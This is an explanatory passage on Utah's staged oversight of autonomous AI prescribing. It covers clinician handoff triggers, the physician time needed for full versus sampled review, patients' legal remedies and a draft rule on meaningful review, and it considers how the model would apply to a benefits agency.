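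Individual patients also need a way to return to a human clinician. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. The patient's request is the most important of these triggers because it works even if the software fails to detect that a clinician is needed.

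The company also needs enough physicians to do the extra reviewing. At five minutes per review, having two physicians approve 1,000 prescriptions a month takes about 167 hours, while having one check a 10% sample takes about eight. A company that has kept only enough physicians for the sample can't return to the first stage, even if its agreement with the state requires it. It would have to stop prescribing until it found more, so the agreement should make stopping the default.

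Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's 12-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), people physically harmed by Nolla's AI can still use any legal remedy that the agreement doesn't expressly waive. The state may write stricter terms into permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that, under a draft the state published on 24 November, a review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician checks "the specific output for the specific individual" before the patient receives anything. Spot checks could continue under such a law, but they wouldn't count as meaningful review of the prescriptions they left out.

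A benefits agency that copied Utah's stages would find its errors harder to measure. A patient whose cream causes a rash will probably notice within days and can report it, but a claimant whom the software wrongly refuses may believe the refusal letter and never complain. The agency would need larger samples and have to reopen refusals that nobody had contested. It might reach the last stage quickly for approvals but never for refusals.
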